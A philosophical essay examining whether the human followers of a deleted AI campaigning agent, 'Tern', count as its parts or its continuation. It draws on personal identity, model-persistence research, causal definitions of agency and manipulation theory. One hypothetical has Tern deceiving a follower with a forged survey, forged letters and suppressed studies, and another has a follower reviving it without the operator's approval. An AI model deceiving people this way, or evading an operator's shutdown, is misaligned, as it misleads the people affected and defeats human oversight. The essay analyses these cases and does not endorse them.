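Requiring causal dependence rules out people who opposed the dam before they had heard of Tern, but not the pupil, who has her goal because of her teacher. A stricter version would require continuing dependence, so that if the teacher's goal changed, the pupil's would change with it. Omar would probably fail that test, because he would have argued with Tern if it had started supporting the dam. Rosa might have passed while Tern was running, but her goal cannot depend on Tern's present goals now that Tern has none.

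Adding memory excludes the pupil more directly, because she remembers the lessons as the student. It would again include Dev's system, which could use Tern's records to pick up unfinished work. But a biographer could read the same records. She would treat an entry such as "I promised a reply by Friday" as a fact about Tern, whereas the new system might treat it as a promise to keep. That difference seems important, but a confused reader could also treat Tern's promise as her own, and she would be mistaken.

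The most promising condition is mutual responsiveness. Arbel and colleagues cite Locke for the idea that mental states belong to one thinker if they are disposed to interact with one another, and with no others, in the way mental states characteristically do. That is closer to modern functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do, than to Locke's talk of consciousness, but it still fits ordinary cases. If Omar learns that a hearing has moved to Thursday, his plans for Wednesday change without one part of him having to persuade another. When Tern learned the new date, it had to tell Omar, who could have doubted it.

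Experienced co-pilots may respond to each other almost as smoothly without becoming one person, and people sometimes fail to connect two things they know. So the condition probably comes in degrees. But the deletion ended all responsiveness between Tern and its followers, so this repair to the account also excludes all of them. It also makes the shared goal matter little, because two states can interact in this way whether or not they serve the same goal.

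### Surviving in everyone

In *Surviving Death* (2010), Mark Johnston goes further than the conclusion about pupils and argues that a good person can literally survive death in other people. He denies that anyone has a lasting inner self whose continuation would justify special concern for her own future. In his view, what counts as a person's survival depends on which future people she is most deeply disposed to care about as she cares about herself.

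Johnston imagines people who sleep through the winter and regard whoever wakes up in spring as someone new, and others who treat teletransportation as an ordinary way to travel. He thinks that each group is right about its own survival. He concludes that a truly good person, who gives everyone's interests the same weight as her own, including those of people not yet born, lives on in humankind and can have many bodies at once.

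A critic can object that Johnston has reversed the order of explanation. People ordinarily care about tomorrow's pain in a special way because it will be theirs, and caring about someone else's pain does not make it theirs. A mother may care about her son as much as about herself, but she doesn't go on living in him after her death. Johnston can reply that he means something deeper and more impartial than a parent's love. But the people in whom the good person supposedly survives would still have their own memories, plans and deaths, and most would never have heard of her. It is hard to see why this would be her survival rather than the survival of what she cared about.

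Even if Johnston is right, his argument gives followers no special status, because survival depends on what the one who died cared about, not on who took up the cause. If Tern had been good in Johnston's sense, it would survive in the dam's builder as much as in Omar. If it cared only about stopping a dam, it would survive in neither.

### Running the program by hand

Followers would have a stronger claim to be parts of Tern if they did the work its processors did. In "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978), Ned Block imagined a billion people running the program of a human mind for an hour. Each person has a two-way radio and a simple instruction about which signal to send when another arrives, and together they control an artificial body. Block used the case against functionalism, because it seems doubtful that the whole system would feel anything. A functionalist can reply that single neurons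 don't understand anything either.

By the behavioural standard, the arrangement doesn't need to feel anything to be an agent. If people ran Tern's program this way and the result drafted objections and kept track of deadlines, Tern would be at work again. They wouldn't need to share its goal, and someone who passed on numbers all day might want the dam built. So people can be parts of an agent without being its followers, and following an agent doesn't by itself make someone part of it.

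People could in principle do a language model's arithmetic with pencils, but not at a useful speed. Suppose that each token, a word or piece of a word, takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, roughly what a model needs if it uses 100 billion weights per token. If each person completes one operation every ten seconds, a million people complete 10⁵ per second:

2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁵ = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days per token.

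The million people would need about 25 years to produce a letter of 400 tokens, not counting the time to read the prompt or pass results around. Tern's five followers, working without sleep, would need about 12,700 years to produce one token. They would also need Tern's 100 billion weights, which the operator has deleted. The followers have Tern's goal and some of its texts, but they don't carry out its computation.

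### What a new model could restore

Dev hopes to give the texts to a machine that is fast enough. He has the best chance of bringing Tern back if Chalmers is right about what people talk to when they talk to an AI. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists Chalmers's five requirements for this interlocutor: it should actually process the messages, last through the conversation, have coherent beliefs and desires, have the beliefs and desires it appears to have, and be a single system. Chalmers favours threads because a service may switch models halfway through a conversation, and a thread can continue across the switch.

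According to the abstract for Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, Chalmers will draw parallels with *Severance*, a television series whose characters have separate memories for work and home. If each thread of memory is a separate individual, one body can host two individuals, and perhaps one thread can pass from Tern's old model to Dev's new one. Dev would need enough of the old context for the new model to continue the thread, and a file containing only "oppose the dam" would not be enough.

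Beckmann and Butlin hold the rival view that a change of model brings a new mind. They base it on the model's internal results, which a transcript leaves out. A model stores these results in a cache for each token it reads or writes, and uses them to produce later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, predicting what follows the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate streams of stored information.

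Some of that information works like an intention. Researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and found that it represented the word "rabbit" before it began writing the line, which it then ended with "rabbit". If another model had taken over after the first two words, "His hunger", it would have received the words but not the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit". The new model cannot use the old cache, so it has to reread the transcript with its own weights and form its own states.

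When the same model moves to another server, rereading the transcript recreates almost the same states, so Beckmann and Butlin allow that one individual might survive the move. Dev might have rebuilt Tern's states from a full transcript if the weights had not been deleted. Now he can get only another model's interpretation of Tern's notes.

The rhyme is a very short plan, however. Tern's plans for the coming month were probably in its files, since it had to reload them in each new session. A new model could recover those plans, and Beckmann and Butlin accept that it might form states with similar content. They also concede that brain surgery could replace a person's mental states just as abruptly, so one could argue that an individual could survive the change. Jonathan Birch rejects their view because he thinks the links between successive steps of processing are too thin for any lasting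 individual, even when one model runs throughout. If he is right, the individual Dev is trying to restore never lasted through a single conversation.

Dev may care less about caches than about Tern's personality. Beckmann and Butlin propose two more candidates for a mind, based on evidence that models have stable personas. One is the part of a conversation in which a single persona is active. The other is the set of mechanisms in a particular model that produces a persona wherever it appears.

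Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious, and edited the cached activity from its earlier replies without changing the wording of the conversation. When they asked "who are you?" ten times in each condition, every reply described the model as a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and as a "language model" with it. They call the result preliminary, but it suggests that a persona lasts partly through stored activity that Dev's text files do not contain.

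Both candidates belong to a particular model, so Dev's system would be a new mind even if it behaved exactly like Tern. It might not behave like Tern for long. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish a persona from a role, which is a shallower performance. When researchers had models play historical figures convincingly, the models' internal representations of what is true stayed largely the same. A helpful assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests. Similarly, a new model might write in Tern's voice but drop the campaign as soon as a user asked it to.

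Engineers who build long-running agents often want to change the model without losing the agent. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) define the lasting part as an identity record, a memory and a "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies, and they treat the model as replaceable. In one case, they moved an established agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude and kept its identity record, memory, code version and task history. In another study, an agent under human supervision completed five round trips between Codex and a system called Muse, each on the first attempt. They say these results do not show that the agent behaves the same way on each model, and they make no claim about metaphysical persistence.

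Under their rules, a new system continues an agent after a plain change of model only if the identity record and code stay the same and the memory extends the old memory instead of starting again. The old system must also stop before the new one takes over, and a trusted custodian must approve the change. Without such rules, anyone could copy a folder to two servers and have two systems with the same name, each claiming to be the original.

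Dev has Tern's memory and prompts, though perhaps not its code and tools. He does not have the operator's approval, because the operator meant to end Tern. By Zhao and Zhao's rules, he would at most be creating a descendant with a new identity. If the operator had moved the complete set of files to the same new model, the result would have counted as Tern. If Dev had managed to copy everything, his system would differ from the operator's only in who had authorised the move, and a user who wrote to both might not be able to tell them apart.

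## Causal tests for a single agent

While Tern ran, Rosa and Omar both opposed the dam, so their letters alone might not have shown whether one depended on Tern more than the other. An experimenter could learn more by giving Tern the opposite goal and seeing who began to support the dam. Some AI safety researchers define agents by how they would respond to such experiments, and others have extended the idea to groups.

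### Firms, rocks and mice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on observations. A firm, for example, would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it blocks the water only by accident. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on this account.

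Kenton and colleagues state their definition using causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Suppose that Rosa and Omar both write more letters when a hearing is close. The graph has one arrow from the hearing date to Rosa's letters and another to Omar's. The two sets of letters increase together, but neither causes the other. An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. If someone takes away Rosa's computer and Omar writes as many letters as before, that is evidence that no arrow runs from her letters to his.

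Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it tries to go left. If someone changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, the two numbers swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left.

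To represent this, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable, describing how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. In the example, the mechanism variables are the odds of slipping, the odds for the cheese's location, and the mouse's rule for choosing a direction. An arrow from the cheese odds to the mouse's rule means that the rule would change if the odds did. The mouse must have a chance to learn that the odds have changed. If someone moves the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on its rule, the mouse may go the wrong way and still be an agent.

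The same method can separate goals from means. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position was only a means. A variable is a goal if the policy still responds to changes in that variable's mechanism even when the variable no longer affects anything else. The response must also disappear when the agent's action has no effects, because otherwise the agent isn't responding for the sake of a result.

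A thermostat does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say much the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, once training has ended and the policy no longer changes. Tern's weights were also fixed, but it could read that a newspaper had stopped printing letters and change its campaign plans. It therefore adapts if "policy" means its current plan, but may not if the word means the fixed rule by which its weights turn text into a reply.

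### An adviser and someone who takes its advice

Some learning systems have two components, an actor and a critic. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues model the critic as aiming only at accurate estimates and the actor as aiming only at a high estimate. If actions start to have different effects, the critic revises its estimates and the actor chooses a different action. But if an experimenter holds the estimates fixed, the actor keeps choosing the same action.

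Rosa resembled the actor. If the newspapers had stopped printing letters about the dam and Tern had learned of the change, it would have told her to write to officials, and she would have done so. If Tern had not learned of the change, she would have kept writing to newspapers. She would still have been an agent on this account, as the actor is, because her choices responded to Tern's advice. The graph would show two agents, and Rosa's goal would be to follow the advice.

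The actor and the critic together pursue the reward, though neither aims at it individually. Kenton and colleagues therefore also draw a coarser graph, which leaves out the critic and shows one agent maximising reward. They do not explain what justifies this second graph.

### One agent as a prediction about many

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) begin with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. An agent responds rationally to a utility function if it chooses a policy that some standard of rationality allows, no matter how everything else in the model behaves. Their main standard is best response, which allows a policy only if no other policy would have given a higher expected utility in the circumstances.

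This definition is too broad because it counts even a rock as an agent. A utility function could give every outcome the same value, which would make every policy a best response, including the rock's. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it would follow different policies in at least two sets of circumstances. This condition excludes the rock but not the mouse.

To find out whether a group is a collective agent, they compare two causal models. The detailed model contains every member, and the simpler one treats the group as a single decision-maker. The researcher has to say which variables in the detailed model correspond to each variable in the simpler one, and how values and interventions translate. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if the following holds for every intervention that has a translation, and also when nobody intervenes:

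translated result of the intervention in the detailed model = result of the translated intervention in the simpler model.

If the decision-maker in the simpler model also responds rationally to some utility function, it makes sense to view the group as one agent. List and Pettit look for a group's beliefs and goals, but Jørgensen and colleagues ask only whether treating the group as a rational agent predicts what it does.

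They prove that the actor and critic pass this test in a problem with one step, two actions and two states. Suppose that action A leads to the better state with probability 0.2 and action B with probability 0.8, and that the chance of a reward is 0.9 in the better state and 0.1 in the other. The critic's estimates are then

A: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

B: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and the actor picks B. If an experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions, the estimates swap and the actor picks A. A model with no critic, in which a single agent maximises the reward, predicts the same choice both times.

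Before the shutdown, a similar model might have worked for Rosa and Tern. Someone could have predicted where Rosa would send her letters by asking where they would do the most to stop the dam, without knowing that Tern had advised her. In that sense the two could count as one agent, even though Rosa was not part of Tern's mind. But that agent would be the pair, and Tern would be only one of its members.

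Sharing a goal doesn't guarantee this result. Suppose Tern and Omar must each choose between the courts and the press, and their efforts are worth 2 if both choose the courts, 1 if both choose the press, and 0 if they split up. One agent in charge of both would choose the courts. Two agents who each respond as well as possible to the other might both stay with the press, because neither gains by switching alone. Jørgensen and colleagues use an example with these payoffs to show that two agents with the same utility function need not form a collective agent. If each instead chooses assuming that the other will adapt, both choose the courts, and the one-agent model is valid.

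The method of Kenton and colleagues can err in the opposite direction. In an "assistance game", a robot has to work out the preferences of the human it helps, and both are rewarded according to how well those preferences are met. The algorithm assigns all the decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues call this result incorrect and hope to find a way to distinguish agents that share a utility function. Until someone does, the algorithm could merge Omar with Tern if a modeller assumed that both cared only about the dam.

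### Countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also ran a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world's total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. The interventions lower *a*, the benefit that citizens get from polluting, as a tax or a persuasive campaign might. The question is whether one can predict the effects by treating each country as a single agent with a utility function of the same form.

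They compared three ways of deciding. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism (VCG), citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting worthwhile, and the country picks the level that gives its citizens the highest total utility. Under median voting, it adopts the median vote. Under random dictator, one citizen chosen by lot decides. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of interventions to predict how changes in citizens' preferences affect the countries' preferences, then tested it on 500 others. The baseline always predicted the outcome that would have occurred without intervention.

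| How the countries decide | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The good result for VCG follows from the set-up. The sum of the utilities of a country's citizens has the same form as a single citizen's utility, so the country acts exactly like one very large citizen. The small remaining error comes from the network. The median result is more informative, because Jørgensen and colleagues had no such proof that a one-agent model would fit.

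The random dictator result is harder to interpret. Jørgensen and colleagues say it shows how difficult it is to learn a translation for this mechanism, but they do not claim that none exists. The network also had no information about which citizen would be chosen at random, so it could hardly have predicted each outcome closely. The researchers describe the example as a proof of concept and say they chose simplicity over realistic assumptions.

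In the simulation's model, a campaigner who changes what citizens want intervenes on the country from outside, even if the campaign decides the vote. Likewise, if Tern had persuaded a thousand voters to oppose a dam, Tern would have changed what a collective agent did without being part of that agent.

### Changing Tern's goal

The experiment with Tern needs two interventions. One changes Tern's goal to supporting the dam. The other makes the newspapers stop printing letters about the dam and hides this from Tern, to show which followers can adapt without its help. The table gives the likely results before the shutdown and what each follower could do afterwards. The table treats Rosa as someone who only forwards what Tern writes.

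| | Tern starts to support the dam | Newspapers stop printing letters, and Tern doesn't know | After the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Her letters now support the dam | She keeps sending letters to newspapers | She can only repeat old messages |
| Omar | He keeps opposing the dam and argues with Tern | He tries something else | He goes on adapting |
| The committee | It may no longer vote to sue | Lena and Karl can propose another step | It adapts when Lena and Karl agree |
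| Dev | He copies the files anyway | He has no reason to change anything | He looks for another model |

Tern and Omar both oppose the dam, so a model that treats them as one agent with Tern's goal fits their behavior until someone changes that goal. The model then predicts that Omar will support the dam, but he doesn't. The same model applied to Tern and Rosa correctly predicts that her letters will change sides. Dev may be more attached to Tern than anyone else is, but his copying depends less on Tern's goal than Rosa's letters do.

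A defender could still describe Tern and Omar as one agent with the strange goal that Tern argue for the dam while Omar argues against it. Jørgensen and colleagues place few limits on how a change in the members may change the group's goal, and they expect any further limits to come from the context. Here, it seems fair to require that the group adopt Tern's new goal, because otherwise there is little reason to think of the group as Tern's.

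Rosa is also less predictable than an actor in a computer program. She wants to stop the dam, so she might refuse to send the first letter that praised it. Her refusal would show that she had a policy of her own all along, which her obedience had hidden. Or she might send a mildly favourable letter and refuse an enthusiastic one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) defines a measure that would suit such partial results. It quantifies how goal-directed a system's behaviour is with respect to a given utility function, so one could in principle measure Rosa's letters against both Tern's new goal and her own.

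Omar's result depends on when Tern's goal changes. If it had changed before they met, Tern would have given him the case for the dam, and he might now be campaigning for it. In this respect, his conversations with Tern are rather like the process that produced the thermostat. But unlike the thermostat, which adapts only through its designers, Omar adapts to new events by himself. He is an agent whether or not we count the conversations, which explain only why he has his goal.

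Tern may also have been trying to change Omar's beliefs, rather than changing them by accident. Kenton and colleagues make this distinction for systems that recommend online content. A system is influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way if it would choose different content when those opinions responded to it differently. Similarly, Tern was aiming at Omar's beliefs if it would have told him stories instead of statistics on learning that stories moved him more. That would make Omar a target of Tern's plans, but not necessarily part of the same agent.

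### What fixed parts cannot do

Jørgensen and colleagues prove a result, their Proposition 16, that applies to followers who only repeat what they have. It has three conditions:

- The simpler model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one, meaning that every intervention on the simpler model's mechanisms corresponds to at least one intervention on the detailed model's.
- The translation of the decision-maker's inputs loses no information, so that different inputs in the detailed model stay different in the simpler one.
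- Every part that makes up the decision-maker has a fixed policy, which stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms in the model.

If all three hold, the decision-maker in the simpler model is not a non-trivial agent. This means that combining parts whose policies respond to nothing cannot produce a responsive agent.

The proof compares any two sets of circumstances in the simpler model. Because the abstraction is strong, an intervention on the detailed model can produce each one. The parts follow the same policies in both, and translating the inputs loses no information, so the decision-maker's policy is also the same in both.

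The condition about inputs is there because a vague description can make a fixed rule look flexible. Suppose a program forwards every email from the north of the valley to the minister and every email from the south to a newspaper. If the simpler model includes only the fact that an email arrived, the program will seem to change its policy whenever more people in the south start writing.

If Rosa is a pure relay, her policy is fixed after the shutdown. Her letters will still give the old date even if the authority moves the hearing. A thousand such people, each repeating the last message Tern sent them, could not together form a non-trivial agent either, provided the other two conditions held.

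Few people are so inflexible. Kenton and colleagues expect their method to classify humans as agents reliably, because people usually change what they do when they learn that the consequences will be different. If even one of the thousand would stop when the builder threatened to sue, and the model included that threat, the proposition would no longer apply. The converse of the proposition also doesn't follow. Omar's policy responds to many things, but this doesn't show that he and the other followers form an agent together.

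### Whether the most dependent followers stop mattering

The cases of Rosa and Omar, like that of the group in which Tern made every decision, suggest that the followers most like parts of Tern can do the least for its goal once it stops. Rosa resembled a part because her letters followed Tern's policy rather than her own, so they had no policy to follow once the operator deleted Tern. Omar had his own policy, which made him a separate agent and also let him continue.

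The committee is an exception. If Tern had started to support the dam and voted against both findings, the committee would not have sued, so its decision depended on Tern, just as Rosa's letters did. Yet the committee can still respond to events after the shutdown, because its members had other sources of information and could change their votes without Tern. To predict which followers will continue, an operator therefore has to know both whether a follower's acts depended on Tern and whether she could adapt without it.

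A dependent follower can also have a large effect without adapting. Tern's last message to Rosa might have been a finished court application with instructions to file it on Monday. If she files it and a judge halts construction for a year, she has done more for the goal than Omar has, even though she only followed instructions. A list of contingencies like the one Tern might have left for Lena and Karl would extend her usefulness. But the list would not change if filing an objection stopped having the effect Tern expected, just as a learning system's policy does not change after training has ended.

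Rosa might find someone else to obey. If Dev starts a new system and she forwards its letters, she matters again, whether or not the new system is Tern. She might also discover that she can plan a campaign without Tern. Changing the goal would not reveal this ability, because that test shows how Rosa acts while Tern is advising her.

A follower who can continue independently may still stop. Omar makes his own plans, but he may have enjoyed discussing them with Tern and lose heart when it is gone.

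### Goals, variables and time

Even perfect knowledge of what a system does would not reveal a unique utility function. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can count as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Interventions rule out some explanations but usually leave several. If Rosa forwards a letter in favour of the dam, she may want to do whatever Tern says, or she may want what is best for the valley and trust Tern to know what that is. Her letters would be the same either way. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that measures based on behaviour depend on what the researcher has already assumed about goals and agents. Looking inside the system does not avoid this difficulty, because someone still has to interpret its internal states.

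The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues describe a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer so that it will give correct readings. If the graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the reading, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer appears as the decision. An investigator who had never heard of Tern could make a more serious mistake by leaving Tern out of the graph. Rosa's letters would then seem to respond intelligently to the news, and she would look as independent as Omar.

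Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system is an agent always depends on a frame, which includes where one draws the system's boundary, which causal variables one uses, and what one counts as a goal or as adapting. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which one could treat as part of the person or of the surroundings. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong here, because an operator who wants to predict the effects of deleting Tern needs separate variables for Tern and its followers. A model with a single variable for "the campaign" cannot represent deleting Tern alone.

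*When is an action caused from within?* (2019) suggests a way to find boundaries that depends less on what the researcher wants to predict. It describes an agent as a physical system that defines and maintains its own stable causal borders, and whose actions originate inside them. Researchers can look for these borders by finding highly integrated groups of elements within a larger network. Rosa and Tern would probably count as two systems, because far more happened inside each than passed between them in messages. It is less clear that Tern maintained its own borders, because the operator decided which processes ran.

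These tests don't provide a theory of identity over time. The models of Jørgensen and colleagues describe policies that fit together at an equilibrium, but they cannot represent an agent at one time as the same individual as an agent at another. If a one-agent model predicted Rosa's letters as accurately when Dev's new system advised her as it had when Tern did, that would be evidence that the new system was similar to Tern, not that it was Tern.

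The tests are also largely untried. Jørgensen and colleagues leave applications to groups of language-model agents for future work, and no published experiment appears to apply their framework to an AI system with human followers. Tom Everitt, a co-author of *Discovering Agents*, says in a comment under a forum post by zac_kenton that the work is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, and that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant". An operator could still use the idea without the algorithms, by pausing Tern for a week before deleting it and seeing which of its followers changed their plans when something unexpected happened. This would be less disruptive than giving Tern the opposite goal, which would put letters in favour of the dam into real newspapers.

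## Followers who were persuaded or manipulated

Omar makes his own plans and adapts them without Tern, but he would not be campaigning if the two had never talked. How Tern changed his mind might affect whether Omar counts as a separate agent. In one version, Tern showed him accurate flood maps, and he checked them before making up his mind. In another, Tern invented a survey, forged letters from frightened residents and kept quiet about every study that favoured the dam. Omar has the same goal and runs the same campaign in both versions, but people might call the deceived Omar Tern's puppet, which would imply that he has no plans of his own.

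### When a goal is one's own

For Harry Frankfurt, a desire is fully a person's own if she wants it to be the one that moves her. Course notes from Pomona College explain his 1971 account with the example of an unwilling addict, who takes a drug although he wishes his craving did not move him. His will is not free, because it is not the will he wants to have. Both versions of Omar pass this test, since each wants to stop the dam and is glad to want that. An Omar who wrote letters compulsively and wished he could stop would fail it, even if everything Tern had told him was true.

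Frankfurt accepted that the test ignores where a desire came from. In a passage quoted in De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, he writes that how freely a person acts does not depend on the origin of the conditions that lead him to choose.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that someone is responsible for an action if it comes from a "mechanism", such as ordinary deliberation, that is his own and moderately responsive to reasons. To meet the second condition, he must be someone who would regularly recognise reasons to act differently, in a pattern others can understand, and could act on at least some of them. The mechanism becomes his own partly because he takes responsibility for it.

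The Omar who checked the maps clearly qualifies. The deceived Omar may qualify too, if he would reconsider after learning that the survey was forged. But if Tern also taught him that every correction comes from the builder's publicists, he would treat evidence against his view as evidence for it, and his thinking about the dam would no longer respond to reasons in the required way.

Alfred Mele thinks history matters as well. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) begins with his story of Chuck and Sally. Chuck has deliberately made himself into someone who enjoys killing. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists replaces her values with Chuck's while she sleeps. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, finds that the desire fits everything she now cares about, and kills him. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible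 for the murder he commits but Sally isn't responsible for hers, though the two are now much alike. Mele thinks the psychologists bypassed Sally's capacities to assess, endorse and sustain her own values.

Cyr (2019) gives a milder example in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*. A professor fails to persuade a student called Beth to give up her hobbies, so he has neuroscientists secretly make her care more about her studies. He wanted the same result from the argument and the brainwashing, but only the argument left the decision to Beth.

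The deceived Omar is somewhere between these two treatments. Tern used forged evidence to give him false beliefs about what would harm the valley, but it did not replace his values. He already cared about the valley, and he used his own judgement on the evidence he was given.

| Is the goal Omar's own? | Convinced by true reasons | Systematically deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: he wants this desire to move him | Yes | Yes |
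| Fischer and Ravizza: it comes from his own reasons-responsive thinking | Yes | Yes, unless Tern also taught him to dismiss all contrary evidence |
| Mele: he did not acquire it in a way that bypassed his control over his values | Yes | Unclear: he kept his values but could not assess the facts properly |

### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue that nobody is responsible for anything if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. As Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets out the argument, Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons in each of four cases:

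1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning more selfish and guarantees that he will decide to kill her.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they do not intervene directly.
3. Plum's family and community trained him rigorously to reason that way.
4. Plum is an ordinary human being in a deterministic world.

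In every case, Plum meets Frankfurt's conditions for responsibility and those of Fischer and Ravizza. Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case, and that no two neighbouring cases differ enough to make him responsible in one but not the other. If Pereboom is right, Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either.

"Hard-line" replies deny that the first Plum lacks responsibility. Michael McKenna starts from the fourth Plum instead of the first. He thinks an open-minded person should be undecided about the fourth, and so, if the cases don't differ in any relevant way, should be undecided about the first as well. He also points to new parents and religious converts, some of whom report radical personal changes they neither foresaw nor controlled. We don't usually excuse converts from responsibility for what they do afterwards.

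"Soft-line" replies look for a difference between the cases. Mele's idea of bypassing provides one for Sally, but it can't explain why someone would be less responsible if a manipulator designed him before he had any capacities to bypass. Other philosophers therefore focus on the manipulator. Robyn Repko Waller proposes that a person deserves less blame if another agent intended the action and intervened to bring it about. De Marco and Cyr object that this covers a man who eats a chocolate bar because a friend suggested it. By Waller's test, even the Omar who checked the maps is less responsible for his campaign, though she allows that such differences may be very small.

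Buckareff replies that the first Plum does not decide anything. The neuroscientists guide the process that produces his intention, so the agency is theirs. Hearing that the home team has lost might also make someone reason more selfishly, but he would still be guiding his own deliberation. Unlike a football result, Tern aimed to bring Omar to a particular conclusion, but it couldn't guarantee that he would reach it, as the neuroscientists could with Plum. Buckareff limits his argument to direct manipulation and is unsure which kind of reply suits indirect manipulation. Lying to someone over several weeks seems closer to the indirect kind.

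### Responsible, authentic, or part of another agent

Even if Omar's goal is not really his, it need not be Tern's, and having Tern's goal would not make Omar part of Tern. De Marco and Cyr describe a woman called Natalie, who was as gentle as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm gave her a killer's values overnight. Her new desires may not be authentically hers, and many people would say she isn't responsible for acting on them. But the storm is not an agent, so there is no other agent for her to be part of.

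Lena, by contrast, is part of the committee, which may well be an agent, but her goals are her own and she is responsible for how she votes. So a person can be part of another agent without losing her own goals or responsibility.

Responsibility and authenticity can also exist without each other. Fischer suggests that when people hesitate to blame a manipulated person, they may be reacting to her lack of autonomy, which he does not think responsibility requires. Beth could then be responsible for skipping a camping trip even if her new devotion to study is not authentically hers. Omar might be an example of the opposite. If he gives a court Tern's forged survey, believing it is genuine, his wish to protect the valley is his own, but he is not to blame for the forgery.

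De Marco and Cyr point out that Sally's case would seem no different if the psychologists had died as soon as they finished manipulating her. Her excuse could not then be that she is part of a larger agent that includes them, because they would no longer exist. The same is true of Omar after the shutdown. If Tern's lies reduce his responsibility for what he does next year, the reason is what Tern did in the past.

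Gideon Yaffe describes a manipulator who watches the victim and steps in whenever he strays, which leaves the victim fewer possible lives. Tern could have done this by answering each of Omar's doubts with a new lie. Since the shutdown, nobody has been there to answer new doubts, so Omar may change his mind if he comes across the real survey.

The comparison with a puppet can be made more exact using Marcela Herdova's list of features that typically make one person another's tool. They include the following:

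- The manipulator covertly ensures that the victim acts in certain ways and has an interest in those acts.
- The victim would not otherwise have acted in those ways.
- The victim would have done something else if the manipulator had wanted it.
- The influence does not run in both directions.

Much of this could be true of a deceived Omar while Tern was running. It becomes less true with every plan he makes afterwards. If he thinks of a petition the following spring, Tern neither foresaw it nor wanted anything in particular about it. Besides, a tool, such as a carpenter's hammer, is not usually part of its user.

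Buckareff concludes that manipulation does not merge two agents into one. Plum and the neuroscientists who manipulate him might loosely form one system, but Buckareff denies that they are a collective agent, because the system pursues neither Plum's goals nor goals that they have all agreed on. He contrasts the neuroscientists with a device implanted in Plum's brain to replace damaged tissue. The device is part of Plum because it has no intentions and does the job that the tissue used to do.

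If the neuroscientists steered Plum at every moment and he no longer formed any intentions, he might be to them what the device is to him. That seems possible, but Tern could not control Omar nearly that much with words. Plum would also stop playing that role as soon as the neuroscientists stopped steering him.

### Innocent agency

Criminal law can also attribute a deceived person's act to the deceiver. A man who wants his wife dead hands her nurse a syringe of poison and says it is the evening's medicine. The nurse injects it. Under the common-law doctrine of innocent agency, courts treat the man as if he had given the injection himself. The nurse is not guilty of murder, because she doesn't know the syringe contains poison. If she knew, she would be guilty too and would no longer be an innocent agent. Unlike a proxy, she never agrees to do the act that the law attributes to the man.

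The doctrine attributes the killing to the man but still treats him and the nurse as two people, since it requires one person to deceive another. The nurse can testify against him. If he dies at noon and she gives the injection at six, no court can try him. The killing is still his doing, but that doesn't make her a surviving part of him.

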